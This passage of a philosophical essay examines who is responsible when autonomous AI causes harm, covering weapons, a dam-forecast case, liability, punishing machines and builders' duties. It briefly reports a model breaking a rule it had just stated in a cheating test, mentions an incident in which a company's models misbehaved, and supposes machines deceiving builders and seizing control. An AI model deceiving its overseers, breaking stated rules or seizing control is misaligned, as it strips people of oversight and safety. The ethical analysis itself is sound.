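2. The programmers are not responsible, provided they were not negligent. They may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and an autonomous weapon can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because his orders do not determine what the weapon chooses.
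4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. Therefore, it is wrong to use such weapons.

He defends the first premise by arguing that we owe it even to our enemies to hold someone responsible for killing them, and that we treat them like vermin if we don't.

The third premise is the most doubtful. Sparrow accepts that an officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, because he accepted that risk by ordering it. If the new weapon were merely unpredictable, the officer would be responsible for its mistakes too. Sparrow thinks the difference is that the weapon really chooses its targets. But if one shell in a thousand goes astray and the weapon makes a terrible choice one time in a thousand, the officer takes the same risk with either. A human subordinate's choice can shift blame away from the officer because the subordinate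 can take the blame, which Sparrow argues a machine cannot do.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices but are too young to be fully responsible for them. This comparison seems to count against him. The adults who send children into battle are more to blame than other commanders, and recruiting children under fifteen is itself a war crime. He could reply that these adults are guilty of recruiting the children and not of each killing. But a commander who sends out armed children, knowing roughly what they are likely to do, can hardly deny responsibility for the killings.

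### One approval and several answers

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts philosophers into those who doubt that the responsibility gap exists, those who accept that it does but see little reason for concern, and those who think it needs attention. Their replies are easiest to compare in a single case.

Suppose an official is in charge of a dam during a storm. A forecasting machine recommends opening the gates within five minutes to keep the dam from overflowing and flooding a town. Engineers would need a day to check the forecast. The machine has been right in 98 of the last 100 emergencies, so the official approves. The forecast is wrong, and the released water drowns a man at a campsite downstream.

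The official could have refused, so she had some control. But she had no way to find out that the forecast was wrong. Refusing was also risky, because judging by the machine's record, it would have put the town in danger 98 times out of 100. It would be unfair to blame her for the death. Sparrow noticed a similar difficulty with fighter pilots who rely on a computer to tell friend from foe.

**The earlier choice to use the machine.** People chose to buy the system, give the official only five minutes, and let the gates open without sounding a siren at the campsite. They had months to think, and because two in every hundred forecasts were wrong, they should have expected a wrong one eventually and prepared for it. Holding them responsible closes most of the gap in responsibility in this case. If they had installed a siren and lightning had destroyed it a minute earlier, there might be nobody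 to blame, but that would also be true if a person had made the forecast.

**Shared responsibility.** The programmers, the buyers and the official's managers all contributed to the death, and some philosophers think that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few. The dam authority can also take responsibility as an organisation, by apologising and changing its procedures. But ten people who share the blame may each feel only a tenth of it. If each had seriously neglected their duty, they would be wrong to feel this, just as two men who push a car off a cliff would be wrong to think themselves only half guilty.

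Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for a robot's actions in advance. If the head of the dam authority did this, she would have a strong reason to ask about sirens. Punishing her would also be fairer than picking a scapegoat after the death, because she would have volunteered. But volunteering for punishment would not make her deserve it, just as a mother who serves her son's prison sentence does not take over his guilt.

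Under strict liability, a company has to pay for certain kinds of harm even if it was not careless. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies this principle to software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after it is sold. A maker therefore cannot escape liability simply by saying that the machine learned the dangerous behaviour on its own.

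The dead man's family would normally have to show that the forecasting software was defective and that the defect caused his death, but not that its maker was careless. A court can presume some of what they have to show if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. But a machine that is right 98% of the time might not be defective, and the family might get nothing from its maker. If they did get money, they would still not know whom to blame, or whether to blame anyone. Sparrow thinks that grieving relatives are owed an answer about who was responsible and why.

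Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that new technology creates no gap in responsibility, because moral responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to it. People hold one another responsible in several ways besides blame. The family can demand an explanation from the authority. The official can say how sorry she is, even though she did nothing wrong, and the managers can take on the duty of preventing another death. These responses are much of what people want after a disaster. But Matthias asked whom we could justly blame, and there may still be nobody.

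Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes a good thing. If the forecast had been right, somebody would have had to choose between the camper and the town, and a machine can spare people the burden of such a choice. Wiener would surely have compared this to the firing squad. Danaher's view is most attractive when every option is terrible and people have agreed on a rule beforehand. In other cases, officials who never feel the burden of a decision have less reason to look for a better option, such as a siren.

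**Meaningful human control.** Many people who want limits on autonomous weapons demand "meaningful human control", which requires more than a person pressing a button. A review of Weizenbaum's book, reposted on the blog akito-fujita (2023), describes a competent manager as someone who understands the basis for a program's decisions and is able and willing to override them. This is a useful test, and the dam official failed it through no fault of her own. She needed an independent second forecast, or a system that raised the alarm hours earlier.

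Such control is not always available. Matthias discusses a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas with no specialist. If a specialist had to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the machine. Sparrow expects armies to drop human oversight because air combat will become too fast for it and because an enemy can jam the radio link. Once one country does this, the others will be under pressure to follow, as in Cade's rivalry between nations. The dam authority is under no such pressure from an enemy, so it has much less excuse for giving up oversight.

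### Whether a machine could answer for itself

Sparrow thinks that to hold someone responsible is to treat them as someone who can properly be praised or blamed, and so rewarded or punished. He thinks that stopping a robot's wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that mattered morally. If it turned out to be innocent, we would have to feel that we had wronged it. A robot like that would be a person in the moral sense, and sending it to war would no longer spare us the deaths of soldiers.

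The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers the case for punishing robots. Developers already use penalties to change how a machine behaves. This looks more like repair than punishment, though someone who thinks punishment is meant to prevent further crimes might therefore see nothing strange in punishing robots. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) quotes a 1974 article in which Versenyi held that whether to blame or praise robots is in principle the same sort of question as whether to service cars.

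Recent machines make the comparison with cars less convincing. In one of the CheatBench tests, Claude Opus 5 broke a rule it had just stated. If a person did that, we would say he knew what he was doing and could have done otherwise. The machine may lack any capacity to feel guilt or to mind being blamed, and nobody knows how to test for that. If it has this capacity, it can also be wronged, so people would have to be as careful about punishing it unfairly as about excusing it wrongly.

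Legal responsibility is simpler, because the law already holds companies liable for damages even though they feel no remorse. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) proposes five criteria for assigning machines purely legal responsibility. A machine's own insurance fund could compensate the dead camper's family. But its makers could keep the fund very small and tell victims to sue the machine, escaping responsibility in the way Wiener feared.

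Even if a machine were fully responsible for what it did, that would not absolve the people behind it. Sparrow says that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. But someone who hires an assassin is guilty of murder even though the assassin acts autonomously.

### If people lost control for good

After a permanent loss of control, people could not prevent what the machines did next, so they would not be responsible for it in the ordinary way. But the people who had lost control might still be responsible for it because of their earlier choices. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but we blame him because he could have chosen not to drink and knew he would be driving.

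If machines seized control, the obvious people to blame would be those who built and released them. They would find it hard to plead ignorance, since the heads of some AI companies have publicly warned of catastrophe. Specific warnings matter even more. In the 2026 incident at OpenAI, the company had some excuse for what its models did before it discovered the problem, but much less for what they did after it resumed training.

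Builders who took every precaution and were still deceived would be less to blame for the failure of those precautions. But they would still have to justify taking the risk, especially on behalf of people who never agreed to it.

Surrender would be harder to judge. Suppose a million firms and government departments each hand over one more decision to machines, each for a sensible reason. No single handover makes a noticeable difference, but together they leave people powerless. The same is true of air pollution, and we still think someone is responsible for that. We blame people most if they knew what was happening and had the power to organise a remedy, which usually means governments. A government could plead that its rivals would have dominated it if it had held back alone. This is a reasonable excuse for not stopping alone, but not for failing to seek an agreement under which everyone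 would stop.

People born afterwards would be in the worst position. They would have had no part in the decision and no way to reverse it.

Strict liability would help little here, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a project with a 1% chance of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion. If the project would earn the company $5 billion, it gains by going ahead. The disaster might also leave no court to hear the case. The law would have to apply beforehand, for example by requiring a licence for the project.

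### What builders owe

Soon after the Second World War, Wiener had to decide what he owed the public when a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper to use in a missile project. He refused in *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947), an open letter in *The Atlantic Monthly*. He wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act". He did not want to take part in bombing defenceless people, so he had to care who received his ideas. He admitted that the researcher could get the paper elsewhere and that his own protest was only "pro forma", but said he did not expect to publish future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

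A few months later, *Pure Science* (Fenwick, 1947), an article in the socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, called the refusal honourable but of limited use. Wiener largely agreed that its use was limited. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), he wrote that scientists could not suppress the new techniques, and that trying to do so would only leave the work to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". In his view, the best they could do was to make sure a large public understood what was coming, and to work in fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology.

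This can be consistent with the letter, although withholding a paper is a small act of suppression. Wiener could believe that nobody can stop a science and also that each scientist can choose what to contribute. He also took the duty to inform the public seriously. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he decided to move from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity", and in 1949 he wrote to the head of the American car workers' union to warn him that automation could cause mass unemployment.

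Jacob Bronowski, a mathematician and writer, thought that refusals like Wiener's could not solve the problem. In *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist* (1956), he argued that a general strike of scientists would not work in practice because too many scientists are fallible. He also thought that a public that expects scientists to keep dangerous discoveries to themselves is asking for more than their personal responsibility covers, since voters elect a parliament to make policy. This is a good reply when a government orders the weapon, as it did with the atomic bomb, but it is less convincing when private companies decide for themselves to build powerful AI.

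Builders do not escape responsibility for a machine just because someone else would have built it if they had not. Many builders use this excuse, which Weizenbaum called "thoroughly immoral". A hired killer is guilty of murder even if his client had another killer waiting. If the excuse were valid and five companies were each ready to build a dangerous machine, all five could use it, and nobody would be responsible for something that one of them had done on purpose.

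Wiener came close to a better version of this argument when he worried about venal engineers. A careful company may claim that the world is safer if it builds the machine before a careless rival does. Whether this is true depends on how the rival reacts. Suppose that if the careful company stays out, the rival builds the machine with a 10% risk of catastrophe. If the careful company joins in, it has an even chance of finishing first, with a machine that carries only a 6% risk, but the rival hurries and the risk from its machine rises to 16%. The overall risk is then 11%, so the careful company has made the world slightly more dangerous. If the rival's risk had risen only to 12%, the overall risk would have been 9%, and joining in would have helped.

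The company is badly placed to make this estimate impartially, because one answer lets it make a great deal of money. One test of its sincerity is whether it supports a binding rule that would stop both it and its rivals. If it is building the machine only because others would, it should welcome such a rule.
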